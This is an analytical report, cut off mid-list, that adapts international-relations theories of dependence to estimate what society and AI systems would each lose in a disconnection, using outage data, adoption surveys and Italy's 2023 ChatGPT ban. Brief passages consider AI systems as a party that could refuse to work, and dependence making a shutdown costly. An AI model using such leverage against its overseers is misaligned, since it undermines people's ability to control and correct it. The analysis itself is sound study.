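# Measuring Who Loses More When Society and Its AI Systems Are Disconnected

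## Sensitivity and vulnerability: two ways to measure dependence

People and AI systems depend on each other to some degree. AI models write software, answer customers and read documents for companies, governments and households. The models run on computers in data centres, which need people to provide electricity, replacement chips and repairs. One way to measure this dependence is to estimate what each side would lose in a disconnection, meaning a loss of AI services to people, of human-supplied inputs to AI systems, or of both.

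If society and its AI systems were disconnected, the loss on the first day would differ from the loss after a year, and the side that suffers more might change. Short outages give little help in measuring either loss. On 3 September 2026, the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini were all practically unavailable for a few hours, and the world carried on, as the Slovenian magazine Monitor reported in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026). A few hours is too short for anyone to hire staff or move to other software, or for most of the damage to build up. Over a year, people would rebuild some of what they had lost but not all of it. The tools for distinguishing the two losses come from the study of relations between states, where the standard case was oil.

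### Keohane and Nye's account

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye set out the distinction in *Interdependence in World Politics*, the opening chapter of their 1977 book *Power and Interdependence*. They first separate interdependence from interconnectedness. A country that imports all its oil probably depends on that oil more than another country depends on imported furs, jewellery and perfume, even if both spend the same amount. The volume of exchange shows that two parties are connected, but they are interdependent only if the exchange has costly effects on both, which need not be equal. The relationship need not benefit anyone. The United States and the Soviet Union were interdependent because each could destroy the other. On this view, counts of AI users or daily queries measure interconnectedness, not how much anyone would miss the service.

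Sensitivity is how quickly a change on one side causes losses on the other, and how large those losses are, while policies stay the same. When oil prices rose in the early 1970s, the United States was less sensitive than Japan because it imported a smaller share of its petroleum. It was still sensitive, as the queues at its petrol stations showed. Policies may stay fixed because governments need years to write new ones, or because they are committed to the existing rules.

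Vulnerability is the liability to keep suffering costs even after policies have changed. Keohane and Nye imagine two countries that each import 35 percent of their petroleum and so look equally sensitive to a price rise. If one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other has no such alternative, the second is more vulnerable. They give a similar example from monetary policy. In the late 1960s, speculators and foreign central banks could hurt both Britain and the United States by moving out of sterling or dollars. The United States was less vulnerable because it could change the rules of the monetary system at a tolerable cost, as it did in August 1971.

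Two graphs show the difference. Each plots the costs of an outside event, such as an oil price rise, over time for three countries, A, B and C. In the first graph, no country changes its policy. A's costs start somewhat higher than B's and much higher than C's. C's costs then gradually fall without any decision by its government, perhaps because higher prices lead people to use less oil. The area under a country's line is its total sensitivity over the period, although the authors add that a proper calculation would discount later costs.

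In the second graph, the countries try to adjust. A changes policy at the start of the second period, for instance by developing its own energy sources, and its costs are almost zero by the third. B and C reduce theirs much less. (The printed caption reads "assume policies unchanged", evidently a mistake, since the text describes the opposite.) A has the largest initial losses but ends up in the best position, so ranking the three countries by initial losses would have misplaced it.

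The second graph's vertical axis, however, shows only costs that come from outside, so A's line can fall to nearly zero while A spends heavily on new wells. The chapter's text counts the cost of such adjustments, and the political willingness to pay it, as part of vulnerability. An estimate of vulnerability therefore has to include that spending.

Keohane and Nye argue that a high import share, though readily taken as proof of vulnerability, suggests only that sensitivity may be high. Their example is bauxite, the ore of aluminium. The United States imported about 85 percent of its supply, but that figure does not show vulnerability until someone has worked out how much time and money substitutes would take. The same applies to a statement that AI handles 85 percent of some task. A firm that still employs the people who used to do the task could replace the AI more easily than one that let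 them go five years ago and has trained nobody since.

They care about vulnerability because it affects power. The less dependent party can threaten to change the relationship, because the change would hurt it less. The threat is weak if it works only until the other side adjusts. Between 1972 and 1975 Soviet grain purchases drove up American grain prices, so the American economy was highly sensitive to them. Yet the United States had bearable alternatives to selling. It could store the grain, let domestic prices fall or give more food aid. The main Soviet alternative to buying was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. This difference gave the American government a bargaining tool, at least while it controlled its own grain policy.

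Sensitivity still matters in the short run, and whenever changing the rules would hurt the parties too much. Keohane and Nye rank it below vulnerability as a source of power, and rank military force above both. They also call asymmetry only a first approximation to bargaining strength, and *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* uses bargaining theory to show that being less dependent does not by itself bring political influence. Vulnerability can also change when it is exploited, so estimates of it can become outdated. In *Joseph S. Nye Jr*, an obituary of his co-author, Keohane (2025) observed that threats based on trade drive large states such as China to become more self-reliant, even at a high price.

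### Baldwin's objection

In *Interdependence and power*, the political scientist Baldwin (1980) accepted the distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability but objected to calling both interdependence. "Dependence" has for centuries meant either that an effect is contingent on something else or that a party relies on something and would be worse off without it. Sensitivity matches the first meaning and vulnerability the second. Baldwin found the second meaning in older writing on world affairs, going back to a seventeenth-century complaint about relying on foreign countries for hemp. He points out that alcohol affects both a drunk and an alcoholic, but only the alcoholic depends on it. He would keep the concept of sensitivity but rename it "mutual sensitivity".

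His own definition is based on the opportunity cost of breaking the relationship, which is what a party gives up by ending it, compared with its likely alternative. He credits the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1945 that a country's gain from trade is another name for the impoverishment it would suffer if trade stopped. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), a study of what makes goods from oil to AI strategic, also builds on Hirschman, who treated a country's dependence as the well-being its trading partners can take away.

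Baldwin's dispute with Keohane and Nye is partly about vocabulary, but one of his arguments matters for measurement. The economist Richard Cooper, whose 1968 book did much to spread the language of sensitivity, had noticed that trade can respond strongly to small price differences because buyers can easily switch to domestic producers. Buyers who can switch that easily don't get much value from the trade, so high sensitivity can go with low dependence. A company that moves its work to a different AI model whenever a competing provider cuts its prices would look very sensitive in Cooper's sense, but it depends on none of the models. This is a stronger objection to Cooper than to Keohane and Nye, who were measuring costs and said in a footnote that their definition differed from his. It is still a good reason to distrust any index of dependence based on how much usage fluctuates.

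Baldwin also sets requirements that writers on dependence tend to neglect. A statement of dependence should specify who depends on whom and for what. The United States, for example, could depend on Saudi Arabia for oil but not for arms-control talks. The statement should also allow for degrees of dependence. It should not infer anything about the wishes of the party being depended on, since children depend on their parents without the parents having arranged it. And it should not add up losses that have no common unit. Money can measure economic losses, but there is no equivalent for political, psychological or cultural ones.

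### What each view changes in an estimate

Consider two invented insurers that use AI to process claims. When the AI stops, each loses €1 million a week. The first can have people processing claims again after 10 weeks, at a one-off cost of €4 million, and will then run €0.1 million a week worse than before. The second needs 30 weeks and €8 million, and will end up €0.5 million a week worse off. If the weekly loss stays flat until the replacement is ready, the total over a period of *T* weeks is

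total loss = *s* × *R* + *K* + *v* × (*T* − *R*)

where *s* is the weekly loss before adjustment, *R* the number of weeks adjustment takes, *K* its one-off cost and *v* the weekly loss that remains.

An analyst using Keohane and Nye's approach reports sensitivity and vulnerability separately. Sensitivity is the same for both insurers, at €1 million a week, or €52 million over a year if nobody does anything. Vulnerability, taken as the adjustment cost plus the loss that remains, is €8.2 million for the first insurer and €19 million for the second over the first year. Baldwin's definition counts the whole cost of the break, which is €18.2 million for the first and €49 million for the second. Under his definition, the weekly €1 million does not measure dependence on its own and enters the total only through the weeks of waiting.

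Baldwin's total is the better measure of what ending the relationship would cost, but it hides early losses that could ruin a party before it can adjust. An insurer whose cash runs out in week six never reaches week ten, so its cheap adjustment plan is worth nothing. Because early losses need their own estimate, this report keeps sensitivity and vulnerability separate. Sensitivity is the cost a party suffers while its policies and arrangements stay unchanged. Vulnerability is the cost it still suffers after adjusting as well as it can, including the cost of adjusting. Baldwin's demand to specify on whom a party depends, and for what, applies to both.

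His definition also sets the point of comparison as the likely situation after the break, which may not resemble life before the relationship began. Mohseni (2026) distinguishes the two for AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, noting that people could fare worse if they and the AI failed to agree than they did before AI existed. For example, a hospital that lost its AI would not get back the clerks and paper files it had ten years earlier.

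### Four quantities for society and AI

Writers who apply Keohane and Nye's ideas to AI usually treat states as the parties. *Sovereign AI* (2025), for example, uses their ideas to argue that no country can be fully self-reliant in AI: the United States needs foreign minerals for chips, China has relied on American semiconductor technology, and the European Union relies on American cloud companies. In this report, the parties are human society and the AI systems it uses. Each has a sensitivity and a vulnerability, so there are four quantities to estimate.

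| | Sensitivity | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Society | What people lose when AI services stop and work is still organised around them | What people still lose once other workers, procedures and software have taken over what they can, plus the cost of the change |
| AI systems | How much operation stops when human-supplied power, chips or maintenance stop and nothing replaces them | How much operation is still missing once other sources have replaced what they can, plus the resources this takes |

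Measuring each side's loss on the first day would fill only the left-hand column. Either society or the AI systems could be like country A, with a terrible first week and a good recovery, or like country B. The two sides may also recover at different speeds, so the side that loses more at first may lose less later.

Existing work on people and AI tends to use one measure of dependence, while the table uses two. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies sociologist Richard Emerson's theory that one party's power over another grows with the other's need and shrinks with the other's alternatives. It argues that an assistant that keeps track of a person's commitments and preferences can work without the person's memory, while the person becomes less and less able to manage without the assistant's. If the stored history cannot be moved to a rival service, a person who leaves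 loses it. This is mostly a claim about vulnerability, and it is plausible for a heavy user, but it covers only one good (remembered history) and one kind of relationship. It does not show which side depends more overall, since the assistant still needs people to keep the data centre running.

Mohseni measures AI's independence as the fraction of its productivity that it keeps when people no longer receive enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. A value of 1 means the AI loses nothing, and 0 means it produces nothing. The measure ignores timing, so it would be the same for a system that fails within a minute and one that runs down over ten years as its chips wear out. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of what AI systems need still requires humans, alongside what the systems can do. The share of maintenance that people carry out today doesn't show this, just as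 the bauxite figure doesn't show vulnerability, which depends on the share that nothing else could take over.

### Where the analogy strains

This analogy comes from relations between states, and AI systems differ from states in ways that affect the estimate. A state has a government that can ration petrol or open a coal mine, and in Keohane and Nye's account vulnerability depends partly on political will. AI systems may have no goals of their own, and they have no common government. At present, companies would do most of the adjusting for them, by finding another electricity supplier or another source of chips.

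How much it matters whether AI systems want anything depends on how the numbers are used. Estimating a loss requires no assumption about anyone's will. We can estimate how much computing would stop in a power failure, just as we can estimate how much production a steelworks would lose. Baldwin's point about children and parents, that dependence implies nothing about what the other party wants, applies here too. Inferring bargaining power requires more than an estimate of the loss, because someone must be able to make a threat or refuse a demand. Mohseni responds by treating AI systems as having preferences only in the sense that they reliably act as if they pursued certain goals, and makes no claim about inner states. Mohseni accepts that if AI is only a tool, the other party is the people who control it. The question is then about bargaining between AI companies and everyone else.

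Ownership also causes an accounting problem. Japan did not own Saudi Arabia, so there was no risk of counting the same loss on both sides, but people own AI systems. When a data centre shuts down, its owners lose revenue, its customers lose a service and its models stop running. The first two losses fall on people, so counting the lost revenue as a loss to "the AI side" would put it on the wrong side of the comparison. It is cleaner to count every cost to owners, workers and users as society's, and to measure the AI systems' loss by the decline in running models, available computing and working equipment. The drawback is that the two sides' losses are then in different units, and Baldwin warned against this kind of calculation.

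Neither society nor AI is a single actor. AI models compete, and a power failure at one company may send its customers to another, so a loss for some systems can be a gain for the rest. Similarly, the people who could order a shutdown may not be the ones it would harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes human dependence in its discussion of why a simple off switch may not be enough. A government may have full legal power to disconnect an AI system but decide against it because hospitals and banks would lose too much.

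## Defining what is cut off, from whom and for how long

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output a day, 20 from functions that use AI and 80 from work without it. When the AI stops, those functions lose half their output on the first day, so total output falls to 90. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any country.

The loss of 10 units is for a general withdrawal without notice, in which every AI model that these functions use stops at once across the whole economy and only people and older software can take over. A different disconnection would give a different loss, so an analyst has to specify the disconnection before estimating anything.

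### Choosing the disconnection

In a provider withdrawal, one company's models disappear and rival models stay available. Suppose one provider supplies 40 percent of the AI in the invented economy, spread evenly across the functions. The economy loses 4 units if none of the provider's customers can switch on the first day, and 2 if half of them can. After a provider withdrawal, customers need a new contract and some testing, whereas after a general withdrawal they need staff.

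Switching works only if rivals have spare computing capacity, and customers of a large provider would all turn to the same few rivals at once. In a Cambridge survey of finance, 69 percent of respondents relied on OpenAI, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026). Some of them may also have contracts with other providers, so a withdrawal by OpenAI would affect all of them but might not stop them all. Rival models may also run in the same company's data centres, in which case one cloud failure could have nearly the same effect as a general withdrawal.

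Real cases differ on several of these points at once. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT and the Pentagon's removal of Claude each took away one provider. The outages of September 2026 affected four chatbots but lasted only hours.

The length of the disconnection affects both the total loss and how people respond to it. If the daily loss of 10 units is spread evenly over 24 hours, a two-hour stop loses at most 0.8 units, and less if people catch up in the evening. Thirty days at the same rate lose 300 units, or three days of normal output. If the disconnection is permanent, the total grows without limit, so it is more useful to report the daily loss that remains after people adjust, or a total that discounts later losses. People's response also depends on how long they expect the disconnection to last. Employers don't retrain staff for an outage that should end by evening, and if it lasts three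 months, they have lost time they could have used to prepare. An estimate should therefore state both the expected and the actual duration.

Notice lets people adjust before the cut. With six months' warning, firms in the invented economy might train staff and keep older software running, so that only 5 units stop on the first day. A cut with long notice therefore can't be used to measure sensitivity, because some adjustment has already reduced the first-day loss. The total should still include the cost of that preparation, even though firms pay it before the cut.

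Society's loss also depends on how many people lose AI. If a firm that produces 1 unit a day loses AI while its competitors keep it, its output may fall by half. If the competitors make up 0.4 units of that, the economy loses only 0.1 units, so adding up firms' private losses would overstate society's loss. If a whole country loses AI, foreign firms can still supply software or translations, but they can't easily supply hospital care. If the whole world loses AI, there is no outside supplier.

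The analyst also has to choose which human-supplied inputs the AI systems lose. If a government bans the use of AI models but leaves the data centres connected, the systems lose their users but no physical inputs. If the electricity is cut, they stop almost at once. If chip deliveries end, the systems keep running at first, but operators can no longer replace chips that fail. "Without human inputs" could mean any of these, so the AI side's loss could range from zero to total. Some cuts hurt both sides and others only one. Turning off the power also takes AI services away from people, whereas an AI company that refuses to serve its customers can keep its computers running.

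### Who stands on the AI side

"The AI" could mean a model, its running copies or the company that owns it. A model is the set of numbers, called weights, that training produces. A running copy is a computer process that uses those weights to answer requests. A power failure stops every running copy but leaves the model intact, because the weights remain in storage. The AI side's loss is therefore total if measured in running copies but zero if measured in models. When a new model replaces an old one, the old model loses all its running copies, but the amount of AI at work may not change.

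The comparison between society and AI systems therefore counts running copies and working computers, not models. Stored weights matter for recovery because operators can use them to restart a model without retraining it.

If AI is only a tool and the other party is its owner, the owner's lost revenue counts as that party's loss instead of society's, and "society" means everyone except the owner. Both losses are then measured in money, which avoids Baldwin's objection about units.

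Treating the owner as the other party also makes the result depend heavily on how long the cutoff lasts. Suppose the provider with 40 percent of the market earns 1 unit a day and refuses to serve anyone. On the first day, its customers lose 4 units and it loses 1. Once the customers have moved to rivals, they might lose only 0.2 units a day, while the provider still loses 1. The provider can therefore threaten them with a few weeks of large losses, but not much more.

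A general withdrawal is a different kind of threat because no single company can carry it out. The providers would have to act together, or a government would have to order it. AI systems themselves would count as the party making the threat only if they could refuse to work and people could not run other copies or models instead.

### Listing critical functions

A critical function is an activity, such as payments, hospital care or grid control, whose interruption quickly harms many people or stops other activities. It makes sense to list these functions before looking for the AI used in them, because a list of AI systems gives each system the same weight. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that firms in the UK financial sector rated only around 7 percent of their AI systems as highly material, and that ten firms accounted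 for 43 percent of all systems. The figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms.

The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, gives a method for judging the materiality of an AI system. An institution considers how critical an operation is, and then how important the AI is to it, which can range from sorting documents to being something the operation cannot run without. The Board separates materiality from risk, the harm an AI system could do. An AI agent with a trivial task but access to sensitive data has low materiality and high risk. Materiality is the better guide to what people would lose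 in a disconnection, since a disconnection removes the AI. The Board also recommends repeating the assessment, because institutions often start using AI in unimportant operations and move it into critical ones as they gain confidence.

For each step of a function, the inventory should record what the AI does. It may advise a person who makes the decision, prepare a decision that a person must approve, or act alone. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the Bank of England survey's results for AI agents, based on the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire:

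- 80 percent used agents to support decisions.
- 46 percent had agents that could carry out actions within fixed rules.
- 22 percent had agents that needed human approval for certain actions.
- 2 percent had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement.

No more than 9 percent of firms used agents, or expected to within a year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes. This suggests that in late 2026 people still made most of the sensitive decisions at these firms. The figures cover only agents and leave out older kinds of AI, such as fraud-detection models. They also count firms, so they don't show what share of decisions goes through an agent.

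A process can depend heavily on AI even when a person makes every decision. For example, a claims handler might approve 200 claims a day that an AI model has prepared, but be able to process only 20 without it. If the AI stops, 90 percent of the work stops too. The inventory therefore needs to record both who makes the decisions and how much work people could do alone. The table records both for the invented economy.

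| What the AI does | Output a day | Share that stops on the first day | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises a person who decides | 8 | one eighth | 1 |
| Prepares decisions for a person to approve | 7 | four sevenths | 4 |
| Acts alone | 5 | all of it | 5 |
| Total | 20 | half | 10 |

In general, the direct loss on the first day is

first-day loss = *y*₁ × *f*₁ + *y*₂ × *f*₂ + …

where *y* is the daily output of each function and *f* the share of it that stops. The sum leaves out knock-on losses in the 80 units that use no AI. The shares are also the hardest numbers to find. An institution that has practised handing work back to people can measure its own. The Financial Stability Board lists such handovers among the forms of human oversight, from a complete shutdown of the AI to a gradual transfer to human operation. It also recommends testing severe scenarios, but its example from a British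 scenario library is an attack in which criminals use AI to get around a bank's controls. Rehearsing that attack tells a bank little about a day without AI.

Suppliers make the inventory harder. A bank may use no AI to run its payroll while its payroll supplier uses a great deal. The Board suggests that contracts should let institutions monitor whether suppliers of critical non-AI services have begun to build AI into them. Even when firms know they are buying AI, they often don't know it well. In the Bank of England survey, 24 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from outside, compared with 77 percent for the ones they had built, according to Wraight. Outside suppliers provided 39 percent of all reported systems but 53 percent of the highly material ones, so the systems firms know less well are overrepresented among those whose failure would matter most.

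An inventory that lists only direct suppliers can also fail to show that several of them depend on the same company. DIGIT reported that the three largest providers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships in the survey. The British Treasury has designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, which places their services to the financial system under regulators' oversight. It has not designated specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

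### What adoption figures count

Surveys of AI use are much easier to find than inventories of this kind. In the US Census Bureau's fortnightly business survey, 24.6 percent of all businesses and 27.6 percent of those in health care and social assistance used AI between 21 September and 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages six rounds of the survey up to early October and reports that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50.

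Changes in the question make it harder to compare results over time. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about use in any business function. From 19 October 2026, after an executive order, the question uses the term "Super Intelligence" for the technology.

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* found in August 2026 that 16 percent of US employees used AI daily, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 53 percent at least a few times a year. Daily use was 44 percent in technology and 29 percent in finance.

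Other measures give much higher rates for businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census survey with two of them. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in at least one part of their organisation, but more than a third of all respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. In payment data from the company Ramp, 55.9 percent of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) describes this figure as covering "more than half of all businesses", but Ramp's data cover only the businesses in its own sample. The rate also depends on whether firms are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 percent of US firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that these firms employed 32 percent of workers.

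Even an accurate adoption rate would not measure dependence, because a business counts as a user whether it drafts one email with AI or screens every payment with it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. But the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Gallup found in May 2026 that only 14 percent of employees whose organisations had introduced AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. If those answers are right, many firms that count as adopters would have lost little had their AI stopped then. But the executives answered in early 2026 at the latest, and AI has improved a great deal since.

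Adoption rates also don't show whether people could take over the work if AI were cut off. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a Census supplement from the same winter in which 95.7 percent of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Most of the people who did the work before AI are therefore probably still employed, but they may no longer do that work or remember how.

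Adoption rates can also understate dependence. A shop that tells the Census Bureau it doesn't use AI may take card payments through a bank that screens every transaction with AI. It would be better to ask businesses how much of a normal day's work they could complete if their own AI and their suppliers' AI were unavailable, and for how many days they could continue.

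## Estimating society's immediate loss

In the invented economy, 10 units of output stop on the first day without AI. The loss over a whole disconnection also depends on how long it lasts, how much of the work people catch up on afterwards, and how far the trouble spreads to activities that use no AI:

loss = (*y*₁ × *f*₁ + *y*₂ × *f*₂ + …) × *d* − *c* + *k*

The part in brackets is the direct first-day loss, and *f* is again the share of each function that stops. The new terms are *d* (the length of the stop in days), *c* (the output that people make up later) and *k* (the knock-on losses elsewhere). The sum measures sensitivity, so it assumes that firms don't hire, retrain or buy other software. People can still work late for a few evenings, since that doesn't change the firm's arrangements.

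| Length of the stop | Output that stops | Caught up later | Knock-on losses | Loss | Loss per day of stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| One day | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Thirty days | 300 | 20 | 60 | 340 | 11.3 |

The figures for catching up and for knock-on losses are invented, like the rest of the economy, but there are reasons to expect the pattern they show. After a two-hour stop, people can clear nearly all the backlog the same evening. After a day they recover less than half, because some of the work, such as a fraud check on a shopper at the till, is no longer useful. After thirty days the backlog is 300 units, and staff have only enough spare hours to clear 20. Knock-on losses take longer to appear. A factory that uses no AI can run on its stocks for a day while a supplier's ordering system is down, but probably not for a month.

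The table leaves out the high cost of the overtime people work to catch up. It also leaves out deaths and injuries, which units of output don't measure, so an interruption of hospital care needs a separate estimate.

### What outages show

Real outages provide good figures for *d* but very little data on the other terms. On 3 September 2026, three of the largest AI services had overlapping outages. The table combines status-page times from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

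| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue, without details |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:00 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error until 15:17; no cause given for later errors |

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for at most about an hour and a half, late in the morning in New York and at the end of the working day in much of Europe. Some requests still got through, so this was milder than a general withdrawal. Monitor counted Gemini as a fourth failure, and users complained about it, but Google acknowledged no incident. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching entry in Google's cloud service history either.

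Nobody has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, apologised to "compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic had earlier rented all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, so a shared fault is plausible for Claude and Grok. ITPro also reports a theory from users that people who couldn't reach those two switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Knowing the cause would help estimate how long such an overlap could last, because one damaged data centre could keep several services down for weeks, while three unrelated faults would rarely coincide for long.

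Failures of a single service are much more common. Notebookcheck calculated from the companies' own availability figures that ChatGPT was down for just under 8 hours in 90 days, and Claude's website for about 13. If all AI in the invented economy failed for 13 hours a quarter, the economy would lose 5.4 of the 9,000 units it produces in a quarter, or 0.06 percent, before any catching up. People may therefore find a service frustratingly unreliable even when its outages reduce economic output very little.

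People can't always tell during an outage how long it will last. OpenAI (2026) describes a failure on 23 July 2026 that began at 07:44 Pacific time with a network maintenance fault at an infrastructure provider. Services first recovered at 11:16, but the provider's automatic defences against cyberattacks then set off a second wave of disruption that lasted until 14:26. A firm that had sent its staff back to their normal work at 11:16 would have had to interrupt them again.

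### Why user reports measure annoyance

The most often quoted evidence that AI outages are getting worse comes from Ookla, whose website Downdetector collects complaints from users. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla analysed 3.72 million US reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had a combined 6 disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

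The 51 disruption days are service-days, so two services failing on the same date count twice. The definition also exaggerates the trend for a service that is growing quickly. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which lowers its median for the whole period, so growth in users can push later days over the threshold even if failures are no worse. ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports, including one with roughly 68,000, but only 2 of the 51 disruption days.

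Even a perfect count of complaints would be a poor measure of loss. On 3 September, ChatGPT's reports peaked at more than 35,000 in the United States and Claude's at roughly 1,400, by Notebookcheck's figures. The loss from ChatGPT's outage may not have been 25 times as large, because reports don't measure how much each user lost. A student with half an essay and an engineer whose company has stopped releasing software each file one report, and an automated process that fails overnight files none. Reports do give some information about work use. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* notes that those about Copilot cluster on weekdays. The same article describes a failure at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 that produced more than 315,000 reports. A failure like that takes down shops and websites along with AI services, so the total loss can't be used to estimate the loss from AI alone.

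Other records of outages have the same limit. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026), a working paper on Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, documents users' frustration, humour and anxiety, but not what they failed to produce.

During a Claude outage on 24 February 2026, the startup founder Yuchen Jin wrote that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped 90 percent. The figure was not based on any measurement. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* put it in the headline, although the article says that Jin was joking.

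Researchers have measured something similar in customer support, where an AI system suggested answers to workers. *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that when the system failed, workers who had been using it still outperformed those who had never had it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. This is good evidence that people don't become helpless the moment the AI stops. It doesn't give a value for *f*, though, because that would require comparing the same workers with and without the system.

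It also concerns an AI that only gave advice. Jin added in the same post that he hadn't typed a line of code in two months. Someone whose AI writes the code will probably lose far more of the day's work than a support worker who loses an AI's advice, even if the 90 percent figure is a guess.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The longest real interruption with good data is Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority blocked the service on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban in late April. Because the ban came without warning and affected only one country, researchers could compare people who lost ChatGPT with similar people who kept it.

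The method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose the share of Italian programmers who publish some code on a given day falls from 20 to 19 percent, while the French share rises from 20 to 21 percent. The estimated effect of the ban is the Italian change minus the French change, or −2 percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison for Italy would have given −1, because it ignores the rise seen in France. The method works only if the Italian share would have risen like the French one without the ban. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the two shares moved together before the ban.

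In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, drawing on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code. They measured whether each user did anything productive on a given day. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, the probability that a user did so rose by 0.012 in Italy relative to the other countries, an increase of about 5 percent on the average of 0.23.

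Output rose when ChatGPT became unavailable, and the whole increase came from less experienced users. They became about 10 percent more likely to produce something, and the quality of their work improved. The effect on experienced users was close to zero. Over a longer window, which still ended on 11 April, the gains shrank and experienced users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), which suggests that they had been using ChatGPT for debugging. There were also signs that Italians quickly got round the ban with virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country.

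Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the result to ChatGPT wasting beginners' time. They cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They also ran a placebo check on actions that don't require ChatGPT, such as making a code repository public, and concluded that seasonal factors were unlikely to explain the result.

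This result is fragile, however. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a significant fall in software releases during the same two working days, followed by a quick recovery. Releases are only one kind of output, so the two versions don't directly contradict each other, but the choice of measure changed the main finding from a loss to a gain. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of how language models affect software development, also points out that the window was short. The data cover only public code, so they exclude most paid work inside companies.

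Investors seemed much more pessimistic. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, examines Italian share prices over the month of the ban. Firms in the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as professional and technical services, returned 8.7 percent less than similar European stocks, according to WashU, Bertomeu's university. Newer and smaller Italian firms did about 7 percent worse than larger, established ones.

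A share price reflects profits for many years ahead, so the 8.7 percent fall does not measure lost output. If a firm worth 15 times its annual profit lost all of one month's profit and then returned to normal, its value should fall by 1/180, or about 0.6 percent. A fall of 8.7 percent corresponds to nearly sixteen months of profit. Either investors expected the ban to last or to lead to tighter rules, or they overreacted, or something else hurt these firms in April 2023. If they expected a lasting ban or tighter rules, the figure is closer to investors' guess at vulnerability than to an estimate of sensitivity.

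The GitHub study is the better guide to the immediate loss because it directly measures what programmers did over a few days, though many of them may have been working in their spare time. The other study measures what investors feared would happen to companies.

The numbers from Italy's ChatGPT ban no longer apply. ChatGPT was less than five months old at the time, and beginners gained from losing it only because it was so often wrong. It was also a chat window that people consulted, whereas programmers now give longer tasks to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and the work stops when the agent does. A similar ban in 2026 would very likely reduce output, possibly by a lot, but no one can estimate how much from the Italian data.

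### When losing access helps

The sum at the start of this section assumes that AI's work is worth having. Some of it may do harm, and losing that work would be a benefit, which the estimate should include as a negative loss.

Financial markets provide an example. The finance researcher Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, used 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that fell within US trading hours. For 2,340 stocks, the study compared each five-minute interval during an outage with the same interval on the five previous trading days. This removes differences between companies and the usual rhythm of the trading day. During outages:

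- Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent and their number of trades by 6.3 percent.
- Price volatility fell by 9 percent.
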